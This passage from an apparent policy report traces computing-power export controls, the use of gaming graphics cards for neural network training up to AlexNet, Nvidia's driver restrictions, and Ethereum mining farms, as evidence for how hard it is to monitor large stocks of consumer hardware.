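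The researchers' figures imply that the lower bound would grow by about 35 per cent a year. This matches the growth of the civilian threshold between January 1996 and August 2000, but is weak evidence because the government relied on the researchers' work when it set the threshold. At that rate, the lower bound would have been about 29,000 MTOPS in January 2002, less than a sixth of the threshold the government announced that month.

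Faster products explain part of the difference. IT World Canada reported that the government based the 190,000 figure mainly on machines with up to 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which it expected to reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. Officials had also changed the method. The 1995 study treated a computer as uncontrollable two years after its launch, but by 2000 the government was setting thresholds based on what manufacturers planned to sell within six months. This change would have raised the threshold even if technology had advanced exactly as expected.

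Goodman and colleagues doubted that detailed projections would hold for much more than a year and recommended an annual review. The government then left the tier 3 thresholds unchanged for three and a half years.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, doubted that the 1995 study had shown computers to be uncontrollable. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) records the auditors' testimony at a September 1998 hearing. They said the study offered no data to show that the machines were available worldwide or that controlling them would cost too much. The study also lacked an assessment, which the government had requested, of what countries of concern could do with the machines. The study's lead author replied that the government did not have the necessary information.

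The auditors added that foreign companies were not readily supplying tier 3 countries with computers above 2,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department called this test of foreign availability a relic of the Cold War. The two sides were partly discussing different things, since a computer with no foreign equivalent can still reach a forbidden buyer through an American dealer or a second-hand sale. According to manufacturers' records, China bought 77 computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to September 1997. Companies could therefore still count their direct sales of such machines, but could not tell from these records how many later changed owners.

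### Clusters of uncontrolled parts

The rules for calculating MTOPS excluded computers joined only by an office network, so a cluster of PCs had no official score, however large. Goodman and colleagues considered such clusters impossible to control because every part was freely available, but left them out of the lower bound because a typical cluster's network was 10 to 100 times slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. For many applications, about 16 workstations could match a more tightly connected machine, but adding further workstations often brought little benefit.

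This omission soon became the controls' main weakness. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components. That was two and a half times the threshold the government announced in August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system was ineffective because countries of concern could connect uncontrolled computers to exceed any threshold then in force. It quoted Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, as warning that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

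The President's reports to Congress in 2000 discussed clusters, but he still set the thresholds by the speed of individual machines. The February and August reports did not mention that clusters had already exceeded the new limits. GAO also found that the August report covered only 22 of 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

The 70,000 MTOPS figure overstated what clusters could do because it ignored their slow networks. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory also told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data by hand. The figure therefore proved that the threshold no longer limited total arithmetic speed, but not that foreign laboratories could do every kind of restricted work.

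GAO collected 12 ideas for replacing or supplementing the controls, including counting processors and indexing the threshold to the TOP500 list. Another idea was to attach a device to each exported computer that would report back to the United States. Officials objected that this required the buyer's cooperation, that an unsupervised buyer could tamper with the device, and that even a working device would not show what the computer was being used for.

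The simplest idea was to raise the threshold to the performance level of computer clusters, which was then 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. A month later, the government set the threshold even higher, at 85,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) again found the justification inadequate because the President had not assessed all the military uses of computers at that level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also asked for a more thorough analysis of the next increase.

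### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Apple used the thresholds in its advertising. In August 1999 it introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that cost about $1,600 to $3,500, and said that export rules kept it out of more than 50 countries. In a television commercial, Apple showed the computer surrounded by tanks and claimed that the US government had classified it as a weapon.

The G4, a home computer, scored more than 2,000 MTOPS, passing a supercomputer threshold the government had set three and a half years earlier. Under a rule in force since 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department ten days before sending such a computer to a tier 3 country. They needed a licence only if an agency objected or another rule applied. Apple could sell the G4 freely in western Europe and Japan, and the government raised the notification level in early 2000.

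In April 2000, a month after Sony's PlayStation 2 went on sale, Japan's trade ministry put it under export control because its image processing might help to guide a missile. Exporters needed permission for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, slightly more than the price of one console. The control was imposed under Japanese law, and it did not stop Sony from launching the console in the United States that October.

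The second story appeared in December 2000, when the website WorldNetDaily reported that Iraq had bought about 4,000 of the consoles for military use. No public evidence has confirmed the purchase. The consoles would also have made a poor supercomputer, because they had no built-in network connection and Sony had not yet released the Linux kit that researchers later used for their clusters.

### Delay, information and cost

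Goodman and colleagues argued that the controls could be useful without stopping every acquisition, as long as they made a hostile government pay more, wait longer, work without the manufacturer's support and risk discovery. They knew of few cases in which such a government had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. But they found that these burdens fell rapidly once a computer was below the lower bound.

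Licensing also gave the government information, because companies had to say who was buying a fast computer, and officials could require conditions such as round-the-clock surveillance or records of the programs it ran. The government lost much of this information when the thresholds rose in 1996. Licence applications fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. Congress later learned that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons centres had obtained American computers, and responded by passing the law that required ten days' notice.

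Officials learned about a sale from the notice, but not how the buyer used the computer. The auditors reported in 1998 that inspections after delivery generally established only where the machine was, and that China had not allowed such inspections. By 2000 officials could still use the controls to detect and delay purchases of large, complete machines, particularly those that needed the manufacturer's engineers. They could not prevent a country from assembling a great deal of computing power, and they received no information about buyers who chose clusters.

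The importance of export controls on computers depended on what the computers were used for. The Energy Department found in June 1998 that faster computers could benefit the nuclear weapons programmes of China, India and Pakistan. This is consistent with the earlier finding that any country could buy enough computing power to design a basic bomb, because a country that can already design one may still want to improve its weapons. The case for continued controls therefore depended on a shrinking set of advanced applications that ran badly on clusters.

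### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, or APP, measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop here is a trillion FLOP/s. Exporters multiply each processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers by a weight and add up the results:

APP = sum of (64-bit speed in trillions of FLOP/s × weight)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised design found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The first threshold was 0.75, so a computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion FLOP/s before crossing it, roughly ten times as much as 190,000 MTOPS had allowed. A computer with vector processors could reach only 0.83 trillion.

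The new measure thus focused controls on machines that few companies made and largely dropped them for machines that anyone could assemble. Its rules still left out processors joined by an ordinary network, even though the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted a cluster of easily available PCs as a high-performance computer.

APP also excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. That suited a measure for scientific simulation, which often needs the extra precision, but not one for AI training. Nvidia's RTX 5090, today's fastest gaming card, performs about 1.6 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, which gives it an APP of about 0.5. That is below the 2006 supercomputer threshold, even though the card performs 16-bit arithmetic about 130 times as fast as 64-bit arithmetic.

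## Graphics cards become the hardware of neural networks, 2001 to 2012

Gaming cards were already a cheap source of arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits when US officials stopped counting it in 2006. Games need huge amounts of 32-bit arithmetic, and so do neural networks, the programs behind nearly all modern AI. A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights and passes the results to the next. Programmable graphics chips went on sale in 2001, and in 2012 a network trained on two gaming cards won the leading image recognition contest.

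### Why a pixel chip can multiply matrices

A game redraws the screen dozens of times a second, and for each frame the computer must work out the colour of a million or more pixels. Every pixel needs much the same short calculation on different data, and none has to wait for its neighbours' results. Graphics chips therefore contain many simple arithmetic units. A PC's main processor has a few complex cores and uses much of its silicon for caches and control circuits that speed up a long sequence of varied instructions. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used an Nvidia gaming card, the GTX 280, whose chip had 240 arithmetic units and could read the card's memory several times as fast as a main processor could read a PC's.

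Running a layer of a neural network is similar work. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and processes 1,000 examples at once. Its weights form one 1,000 × 1,000 table of numbers, or matrix, and the examples form another. Each number in the result comes from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second:

result(i, j) = weight(i, 1) × input(1, j) + … + weight(i, 1000) × input(1000, j)

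None of these million results depends on another, so the chip can compute them in parallel, as it does with pixels. The multiplication takes 2 billion operations but has only 2 million input numbers, each used a thousand times. Once the matrices are in the card's memory, the chip can spend most of its time calculating.

Raina and colleagues' card took about 20 milliseconds to multiply two matrices of this size, and most of that time was spent moving data between the PC's memory and the card's. To avoid this delay, they kept all the network's parameters on the card throughout training and sent the training examples in large batches. This meant that a network had to fit in the card's memory, which was 1 GB on their GTX 280.

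### From shaders to CUDA, 2001 to 2007

Early graphics chips performed a fixed series of steps. Nvidia's GeForce 3, released in 2001, let game developers write short programs, called shaders, to position shapes and colour pixels. Its pixel shaders were limited to a few instructions and low-precision numbers. ATI, Nvidia's main competitor, released the Radeon 9700 Pro in August 2002 with pixel shaders that worked on floating-point numbers, the format that scientific programs use.

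Researchers could now run other calculations on the chip if they expressed them as graphics operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, did this with a Radeon 9700 Pro and a small network that found text in images. To multiply two matrices, they stored them as textures, the pictures that a game wraps around its objects, and had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For each pixel of the rectangle, a shader multiplied a row of one texture by a column of the other and stored the result as the pixel's colour.

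Oh and Jung's method was about 20 times as fast as the PC's processor alone. Creating the textures took nearly 90 per cent of the remaining time, and the network's arithmetic took about 12 per cent. The method sped up running a trained network, but not training one.

Other early methods were no easier. Gauntt (2010) describes one that combined commands from DirectX, Microsoft's graphics software for games, with code hand-tuned for particular chips. Even so, Buck and Purcell's *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs* (2004) pointed to more than a dozen papers on using graphics chips for non-graphical computing.

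In the same year, *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented a language that let programmers use graphics cards without having to think about textures and rectangles. Brook extended C, a language most scientific programmers knew, with commands for applying one operation to a long stream of data. Its software translated these commands into shaders.

Ian Buck, who led the Stanford project, then joined Nvidia and worked on CUDA, which the company released in 2007. CUDA also let programmers write in a version of C, but Nvidia had designed its new chips to run such programs without going through the graphics software. It worked on ordinary gaming cards, starting with the GeForce 8800 of November 2006. Jung, who had disguised matrices as textures in 2004, soon switched to CUDA. *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008), which he co-wrote, lists the need to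 master shading languages as the first of two problems with earlier methods.

Sony tolerated Linux on the PlayStation 3 for a few years and then removed it, whereas Nvidia encouraged scientists to use its gaming cards. The cards that gamers bought could all run CUDA.

### Training on gaming cards

A few researchers had trained small networks on graphics cards before CUDA, but *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes those speed-ups as relatively modest. The first large gains came from Raina and colleagues in 2009. On their GTX 280, training ran between 12 and 72 times as fast as on a dual-core processor, with the largest networks gaining most. The card processed a million examples with a network of 45 million parameters in 29 minutes, while the processor took more than a day. Raina and colleagues had tuned the processor's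 software well, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Networks that required many small multiplications instead of a few large ones ran only about ten times as fast on the card.

"Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors" (2009) reported that a graphics card cut the time to train a network of about 100 million parameters from several weeks to around a day. The networks in the earlier research listed in the paper had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

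Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card in 2010 to set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. Their best network misread 35 of 10,000 digits, an error rate of 0.35 per cent, compared with the previous record of 0.39 per cent. They used back-propagation, a training method from the 1980s that many researchers thought worked poorly on networks with many layers. The card ran it about 40 times as fast as a standard processor. Training the best network took nearly five days and would have taken about half a year without the card. The same group's *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports a speedup of more than 50 times.

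ImageNet was a much harder problem than MNIST, which was small and nearly solved. Its annual contest required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. In 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* described a network of 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which had cost about $500 each at release.

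Their contest entry's five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of images, but a single AlexNet would have won easily with 18.2 per cent.

Each GTX 580 had 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of each layer on each card. The cards could read each other's memory directly but exchanged results only at certain layers. The researchers wrote that memory and training time were the main limits on the network's size, and expected faster cards and larger datasets alone to improve the results.

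| Result | Card and release date | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, January 2004: running a network 20 times as fast | Radeon 9700 Pro, August 2002 | 1.4 years |
| Raina and colleagues, June 2009: training up to 72 times as fast | GTX 280, June 2008 | 1 year |
| Cireşan and colleagues, March 2010: MNIST record | GTX 280, June 2008 | 1.8 years |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, autumn 2012: ImageNet contest | GTX 580, November 2010 | 1.9 years |

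### AlexNet's training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) contains two estimates of AlexNet's training compute. One counts the operations. The network needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as a prediction:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The other estimate uses the cards' peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent:

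2 cards × 1.58 trillion FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The formula for language models, 6 × parameters × training tokens, would give less than a tenth of this if each image counted as one token, because an image network such as AlexNet reuses many of its parameters at different positions in each image.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing power, lists a statistical language model from 2007 that was trained with 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP on 400 processors. In 2012, AlexNet was trained with about two-thirds as much computation on two gaming cards in one PC. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 20 million times higher than AlexNet's total. One RTX 5090 at 40 per cent utilisation could now do the same training computation as AlexNet in under two hours.

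### What researchers were waiting for

AlexNet came about two years after the GTX 580's release, five after CUDA's and ten after the first floating-point pixel shaders. For part of those ten years, the hardware itself was inadequate. A Radeon 9700 Pro had 128 MB of memory, while AlexNet's parameters alone take up 240 MB in 32-bit format.

By mid-2008 hardware was no longer the obstacle, and for the four years before AlexNet researchers mainly lacked software and a problem worth the effort. Six GTX 280s had as much memory as AlexNet's two cards and more peak speed. They would have been more awkward to use together, because they had to exchange data through the PC's main memory, but a university laboratory could easily have afforded them.

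Besides using CUDA, Krizhevsky wrote his own fast code for convolution, the operation that applies the same small set of weights across an image. The group also used several recent improvements in training methods. Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that collections of millions of labelled photographs had only recently become possible, and that smaller collections could not teach a network to recognise objects in realistic settings.

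Researchers' doubts about large networks also slowed progress. Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published results from training large, plain networks on MNIST. This was partly because such networks had seemed to perform no better than shallow ones, and discovering otherwise could take months on ordinary processors.

Krizhevsky and colleagues published their code, so the next group with two gaming cards could start at once without repeating the work. Virginia Tech had similarly benefited from existing cluster software in 2003.

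Training compute grew faster once researchers had adopted graphics cards. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimates that the training compute of record-setting models doubled about every 20 months before 2009 and every 7 months from 2009 to 2016. The second figure is based on only seven models and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12 months. OpenAI's analysis dates the change to 2012. Before then, it was uncommon to use graphics cards for machine learning.

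Gaming cards were at the frontier only briefly. OpenAI's analysis includes VGG, an image network from 2014 that used four Titan Black cards, and Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from 2015 that used 16 Titan X cards. Titans were Nvidia's most expensive gaming cards. The largest runs from 2016 used between 60 and 800 of Nvidia's data-centre cards. Serious use of gaming cards for AI training had begun by 2009, three years before AlexNet, but the leading developers bought purpose-built hardware when training grew to hundreds of chips.

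### Nvidia separates its products

Nvidia began selling data-centre cards under the name Tesla in 2007. The first used the same chip as the GeForce 8800 GTX, with twice the memory. From 2010 Nvidia limited its gaming cards to a quarter of the speed of Tesla cards with the same chip in 64-bit arithmetic. The limit mattered to physicists and engineers but hardly to AI developers, whose networks trained well on 32-bit and later 16-bit numbers.

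The differences that affected AI were in memory and the connections between cards. Nvidia introduced NVLink on its data-centre cards in 2016. Some later gaming cards had a version of it, but the RTX 4090, released in 2022, did not. AlexNet's cards read each other's memory directly, which the 4090's standard driver does not allow. Nvidia also restricted some gaming cards in software to make them less attractive for mining cryptocurrency.

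Companies still put gaming cards in servers despite these differences, because gaming cards were so much cheaper. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) compared the GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 gaming card, with the Tesla V100, which cost more than $9,000. The V100 was about 20 times as fast on 64-bit numbers and also faster on shorter ones. But a technician at a medical research facility told The Register that much of the facility's data did not need the extra precision.

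### The 2017 driver licence

In late 2017, according to The Register, Nvidia added a clause to the GeForce and Titan driver licence that bars the cards from data centres, except for blockchain work. The company could restrict cards it had already sold because they need its driver to work at full speed.

Nvidia said it had never designed these cards for the heat and constant use of a data centre. According to Data Center Dynamics, many people saw the clause as a way to make customers buy Tesla cards. The exception for blockchain work supports that view, since mining also runs cards around the clock.

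The clause did not define a data centre. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Register that data centres are typically large installations, often in racks, that give many users constant access. Nvidia said it did not intend to prohibit research below that scale, and Fortune (2018) reported the company's assurance that most academic projects were too small to count. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of Lambda, a company that sells AI computers, said that drivers released before the change on 30 November 2017 were probably unaffected.

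The best-documented case of enforcement involves Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company. In April 2017 it began renting out servers with four graphics cards for deep learning, at hourly prices from 267 yen, or about $2.50, according to Sakura Internet's *さくらインターネット、「高火力コンピューティング」を時間課金で提供開始* (2017). That December, TechPowerUp published a translation of a notice in which Sakura told customers that Nvidia had written to say that downloading the driver onto its Titan X servers infringed copyright, and had urged it to stop offering them. Sakura stopped taking new orders for those servers while it consulted experts, but continued to offer its Tesla models. Sakura Internet's *高火力シリーズ 仕様一覧* (2025), a price list for the same series, shows V100 data-centre cards.

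Other companies kept renting out GeForce cards. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a start-up founder named two that did so openly and said that one belonged to Nvidia's own start-up programme. The reply confirmed that such use breached the licence but did not mention any action against the two firms. In *NVidia GeForce RTX 4090's*, another user asked about hosting seven RTX 4090s in a data centre, and the reply suggested contacting the sales team. These replies are consistent with Nvidia's 2018 statement to The Register that it would discuss each breach with the user case by case. No court ruling on the clause is publicly known.

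The ban remains in force. Nvidia's driver licence of February 2025 has no exception for blockchain work, and it requires users to provide "reasonably requested information" to show that they comply. But Nvidia must first learn of a breach. Sakura had advertised its servers to the public, and Nvidia is much less likely to notice a company that uses gaming cards only for its own work. Nvidia has gone further with its data-centre chips. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, it announced on 30 November 2026 that non-US cloud companies renting out those chips must prove where the chips are.

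## Cryptocurrency mining farms, before and after bans

In 2017 Nvidia barred its gaming cards from data centres but exempted blockchain work. Cryptocurrency miners were already buying millions of graphics cards a year. By 2022 they had assembled probably the largest collection of consumer hardware ever used for a single purpose other than games, and no government had a list of the owners.

### How Ethereum used graphics cards

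Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, records its transactions in a blockchain, a chain of data blocks that many computers keep copies of. Until September 2022, computers competed to add the next block by guessing a number, a process called mining. A correct guess earned the computer's owner new coins. A miner's chance of winning depended on the hash rate, the number of guesses the machine made per second. The network adjusted the difficulty so that somebody succeeded about every 13 seconds, however many machines took part.

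Bitcoin works in a similar way, but its miners abandoned graphics cards years ago for specialised machines whose chips can only mine. Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine at home, so they chose a calculation that depended mainly on the speed of a chip's memory. *Close to the metal* explains that this gave specialised chips less of an advantage. Some manufacturers sold them anyway, but Neumueller found in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* that they had few advantages over graphics cards until shortly before Ethereum mining ended.

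Ethereum began in July 2015. Its hash rate was below 1 trillion guesses per second (TH/s) at the start of 2016 and nearly 300 TH/s in August 2018, after the price of its coin had risen more than a hundredfold and begun to fall. Many miners then switched off their machines, and the hash rate did not regain its peak until October 2020. It doubled to 611 TH/s by May 2021 and reached about 1,060 TH/s a year later, according to CryptoQuant data in cryptonewz's *Post Merge* (2022).

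### Fourteen million cards in eighteen months

Analysts had to estimate how many graphics cards miners bought, because shops do not ask customers what the cards are for. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, estimated that miners had bought 4.6 million cards from early 2015 to late 2017 (Dow, 2017, *Crypto-currency impact on Add-in Boards*). More than three million of those sales came in 2017, according to CGW's *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (2018).

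The second boom was several times larger. The consultancy Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards in the 18 months to March 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided this by the average price of a desktop card, $1,056, to get about 14.2 million cards. That was roughly a fifth of the desktop cards shipped in the period, or a tenth if laptops are included.

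Miners probably paid more than the average price, which would mean fewer cards, but the estimate of 14.2 million fits the growth in hash rate. If that many cards added about 750 TH/s, each made about 50 million guesses per second, a plausible speed for a mid-range card. The estimate implies that miners bought about 26,000 cards a day. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in three months would take 15,000 RTX 5090s, which are much faster cards, but the miners' purchases show that buyers with enough money can acquire that many consumer cards within days or weeks.

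*Green NFTs* (2022) reports that the average price of an AMD RX 590, a two-year-old card popular with miners, rose from $450 to $850 after November 2020. Miners contributed to the increase, as did a chip shortage and demand from gamers stuck at home during the pandemic. A regulator watching prices would have noticed the increase but could not have told who had the cards.

Even Nvidia's investors did not know how much its business depended on miners. In May 2022 the company paid $5.5 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had failed to disclose mining's contribution to its gaming sales in the 2018 financial year.

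The miners ranged from teenagers with one card to listed companies. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) analysed about 70,000 machines in Nanopool, a group whose members combined their guesses and shared the rewards. Machines with the speed of a single card made up 31 per cent of the total but contributed 3 per cent of the hash rate, while machines with roughly six cards or more contributed about three-quarters. The Block reported in 2022 that small-scale and individual miners still made up most of Ethereum's network. Both findings can be true, since a six-card machine fits in a garage and McDonald's data do not show how many machines each person owned.

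### Estimating the network's electricity use

Anyone could estimate Ethereum's hash rate from the difficulty recorded in its blockchain. Working out the power use was much harder, because the record did not show which machines had made the guesses. The estimates for the days before mining ended differ by a factor of more than twenty. De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, compared several:

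| Basis of the estimate | Power (GW) |
|---|---|
| All miners use the most efficient specialised machine | 0.42 |
| All miners use an efficient gaming card, the RTX 3090 Ti | 2.2 |
| McDonald's mix of hardware | 2.4 |
| Ethereum Energy Consumption Index | 8.9 |
| Miners spend their whole income on electricity at 10 cents per kWh | 9.2 |

Neumueller's estimate, made for Cambridge University, was 2.44 GW, almost exactly the same as McDonald's. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance took its allowances for power supplies and other components from McDonald's work. Still, an estimate far below 2 GW would have to assume that most miners used a specialised machine that had been on sale for less than a year.

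A secret AI training run would have no public measure comparable to a hash rate. Even with Ethereum's hash rate, which told them the total amount of computation quite precisely, analysts could not agree on how much electricity the network used, let alone find the machines.

### What the cards could have trained

The network made about 900 trillion guesses per second just before mining ended. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) calculated that this would take 9.5 million RTX 3080s, or more realistically about 20 million cards of mixed age and speed. An RTX 3080 can perform about 59.5 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s in the mode normally used for training:

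9.5 million cards × 59.5 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s

This equals about 570,000 H100s. Older cards give a lower figure because they were better at mining than at training. Producing the same hash rate would take 33 million RX 590s, which at about 7.1 trillion FLOP/s each would equal only 240,000 H100s. The true total was probably between these two figures.

At 40 per cent utilisation, the network would have performed 10^25 FLOP in 12 to 30 hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model of the period. At that rate, the network would have performed the same amount of computation in one to three days.

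In practice they could not have trained such a model. An RX 590 has 8 GB of memory, so at 16 bytes per parameter it can hold a model of 500 million parameters with no memory left over. A 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 140 of these cards working closely together. Ethereum miners had no reason to buy more memory, because each card only had to hold a file that had grown to about 5 GB by 2022.

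The cards also needed to exchange almost no data. A miner received a short description of the next block and occasionally sent back a successful guess, which even a poor internet connection could handle. Ordinary training of a 3-billion-parameter model would require each machine to send about 6 GB of 16-bit numbers at every step. At 20 megabits per second, that would take 40 minutes, so the machines would spend nearly all their time waiting.

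Connections inside a mining machine were not much better suited to training. Miners often connected each card through a single data lane, which carries about 1 GB/s in each direction, instead of the usual 16. They also saved money by using slow processors and little main memory. McDonald found that a purpose-built machine might use as little as 20 watts for everything except its cards.

Owners could have replaced the weak host machines by buying better PCs for the cards, but this would not have fixed the cards' lack of memory. The network's 240,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents therefore measure how much arithmetic capacity people bought, and are a very poor guide to the largest model they could have trained.

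### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards less attractive to miners. On 18 February 2021 it announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half (NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021)). It also introduced separate cards for miners, called CMP, which earned $526 million according to the figures McDonald cites.

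AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned at the launch that one modified driver would be enough to remove the limiter from every RTX 3060, and that similar locks had rarely lasted. Within a month, Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver that lifted the restriction in some PCs.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter, now called Lite Hash Rate, to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. It did not limit the RTX 3090 or any older cards, whereas Sony had removed Linux from consoles people already owned. By August one mining program could run a limited card at about 70 per cent of its full speed. In February 2022 hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that the company remove the limiter. On 7 May the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed, and another developer did the same within days.

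The limiter lasted a little over 14 months and failed four months before Ethereum mining ended. It may have slowed the growth of mining, but the hash rate rose by about three-quarters between the limiter's extension in May 2021 and its defeat. Miners had a strong incentive to break it, because a faster card immediately earned more money.

Ethereum mining was also easier for Nvidia to detect than AI training would be, because it was one fixed calculation with recognisable features. AI training uses the same matrix multiplications as the AI features that Nvidia advertises to gamers, so it would be harder for a driver to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work.

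### What happened to the cards

On 15 September 2022, an upgrade known as the Merge replaced mining on Ethereum with a system that requires hardly any computing power. The network now chooses who adds each block from people who have deposited coins as security. Miners had known for years that the change was coming, though developers had repeatedly postponed it. The day before the Merge, their cards were using about as much electricity as two large nuclear reactors produce.

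Some miners switched to smaller cryptocurrencies. Neumueller found that the combined hash rate of Ethereum and four alternatives fell by more than half between 8 September and the day of the Merge, and had fallen by 80 per cent by March 2023. The alternatives could not support more miners because they paid too little. De Vries calculated that Ethereum had been paying miners about $22 million a day, while the largest alternative, Ethereum Classic, paid about $0.5 million.

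The number of active cards may have fallen even more. In tests by Tom's Hardware, an RTX 3090 made about twice as many guesses per second on Ergo, one of the alternatives, as on Ethereum Classic, so a card that moved to Ergo counted about double in the total.

Many of the other cards went to gamers. Miners had begun selling before the Merge, and PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that many cards had halved in price since the start of the year. De Vries notes that former mining cards could also end up in cloud computing or AI, and that nobody can trace where they went. Millions of cards thus changed hands within months with no record that a regulator could use.

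CoreWeave, the best-known mining company to move into AI, began that move long before the Merge. Commodities traders founded it in 2017, under the name Atlantic Crypto, to mine Ethereum, and it began renting out computing power in 2019. In early 2022 the research group EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters. EleutherAI had trained it on 96 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips supplied by CoreWeave, not on the company's mining cards. By the end of 2024 CoreWeave had more than 250,000 Nvidia chips in 32 data centres.

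Hive, a Canadian mining company, came closer to reusing its hardware. In 2023 it said it was turning about 38,000 Nvidia cards to AI and other computing. But many of these were workstation and data-centre cards, which have more memory than most gaming cards.

Bitcoin miners are now also moving into AI, though they can reuse even less of their old equipment. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, reports that listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. Their specialised machines cannot train a model, so they supply land, buildings and a connection to the electricity grid. These companies add to the computing power in large data centres, which governments can see.

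### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China banned cryptocurrency mining in the spring of 2021. The results show how well a powerful state can stop an activity that uses a lot of electricity, but not how people gather consumer hardware, because Bitcoin miners use specialised machines.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining. It relies on mining pools, such as BTC.com and Poolin, which record the internet addresses of the miners whose guesses they combine. The figures for China are:

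| Month | China's share of Bitcoin's hash rate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

Mining in China certainly fell sharply. Bitcoin's worldwide hash rate, which does not depend on miners' IP addresses, dropped by 38 per cent in June. Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *Geographic shift* that this roughly matched China's previous share, which suggested that Chinese miners had all stopped at about the same time. Some of their machines then restarted abroad, and by December the worldwide hash rate had almost fully recovered.

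The zero is much harder to believe, because a miner who uses a virtual private network (VPN) appears to be in another country. In August 2021 the data placed more than 9 per cent of all Bitcoin mining in Ireland and Germany combined, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence of growing activity in either country.

Miners also could not have secretly built enough sites in September alone to provide more than a fifth of the world's hash rate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concluded that many had probably kept working while hiding their location, then grew confident enough to connect through services inside China. The sudden return was therefore largely a change in what the data captured. The centre still considered its figures reasonably sound in normal times, because miners lose some income when they use a distant connection. The figures are least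 reliable just after a ban, when a government would most want to know whether the ban is working.

Ethereum's hash rate fell by only 25.5 per cent after the ban. Neumueller suggests this was because less of its mining took place in China. Another possible reason is that a few graphics cards are easier to run discreetly than a warehouse of Bitcoin machines, but there are no data to distinguish the two explanations.

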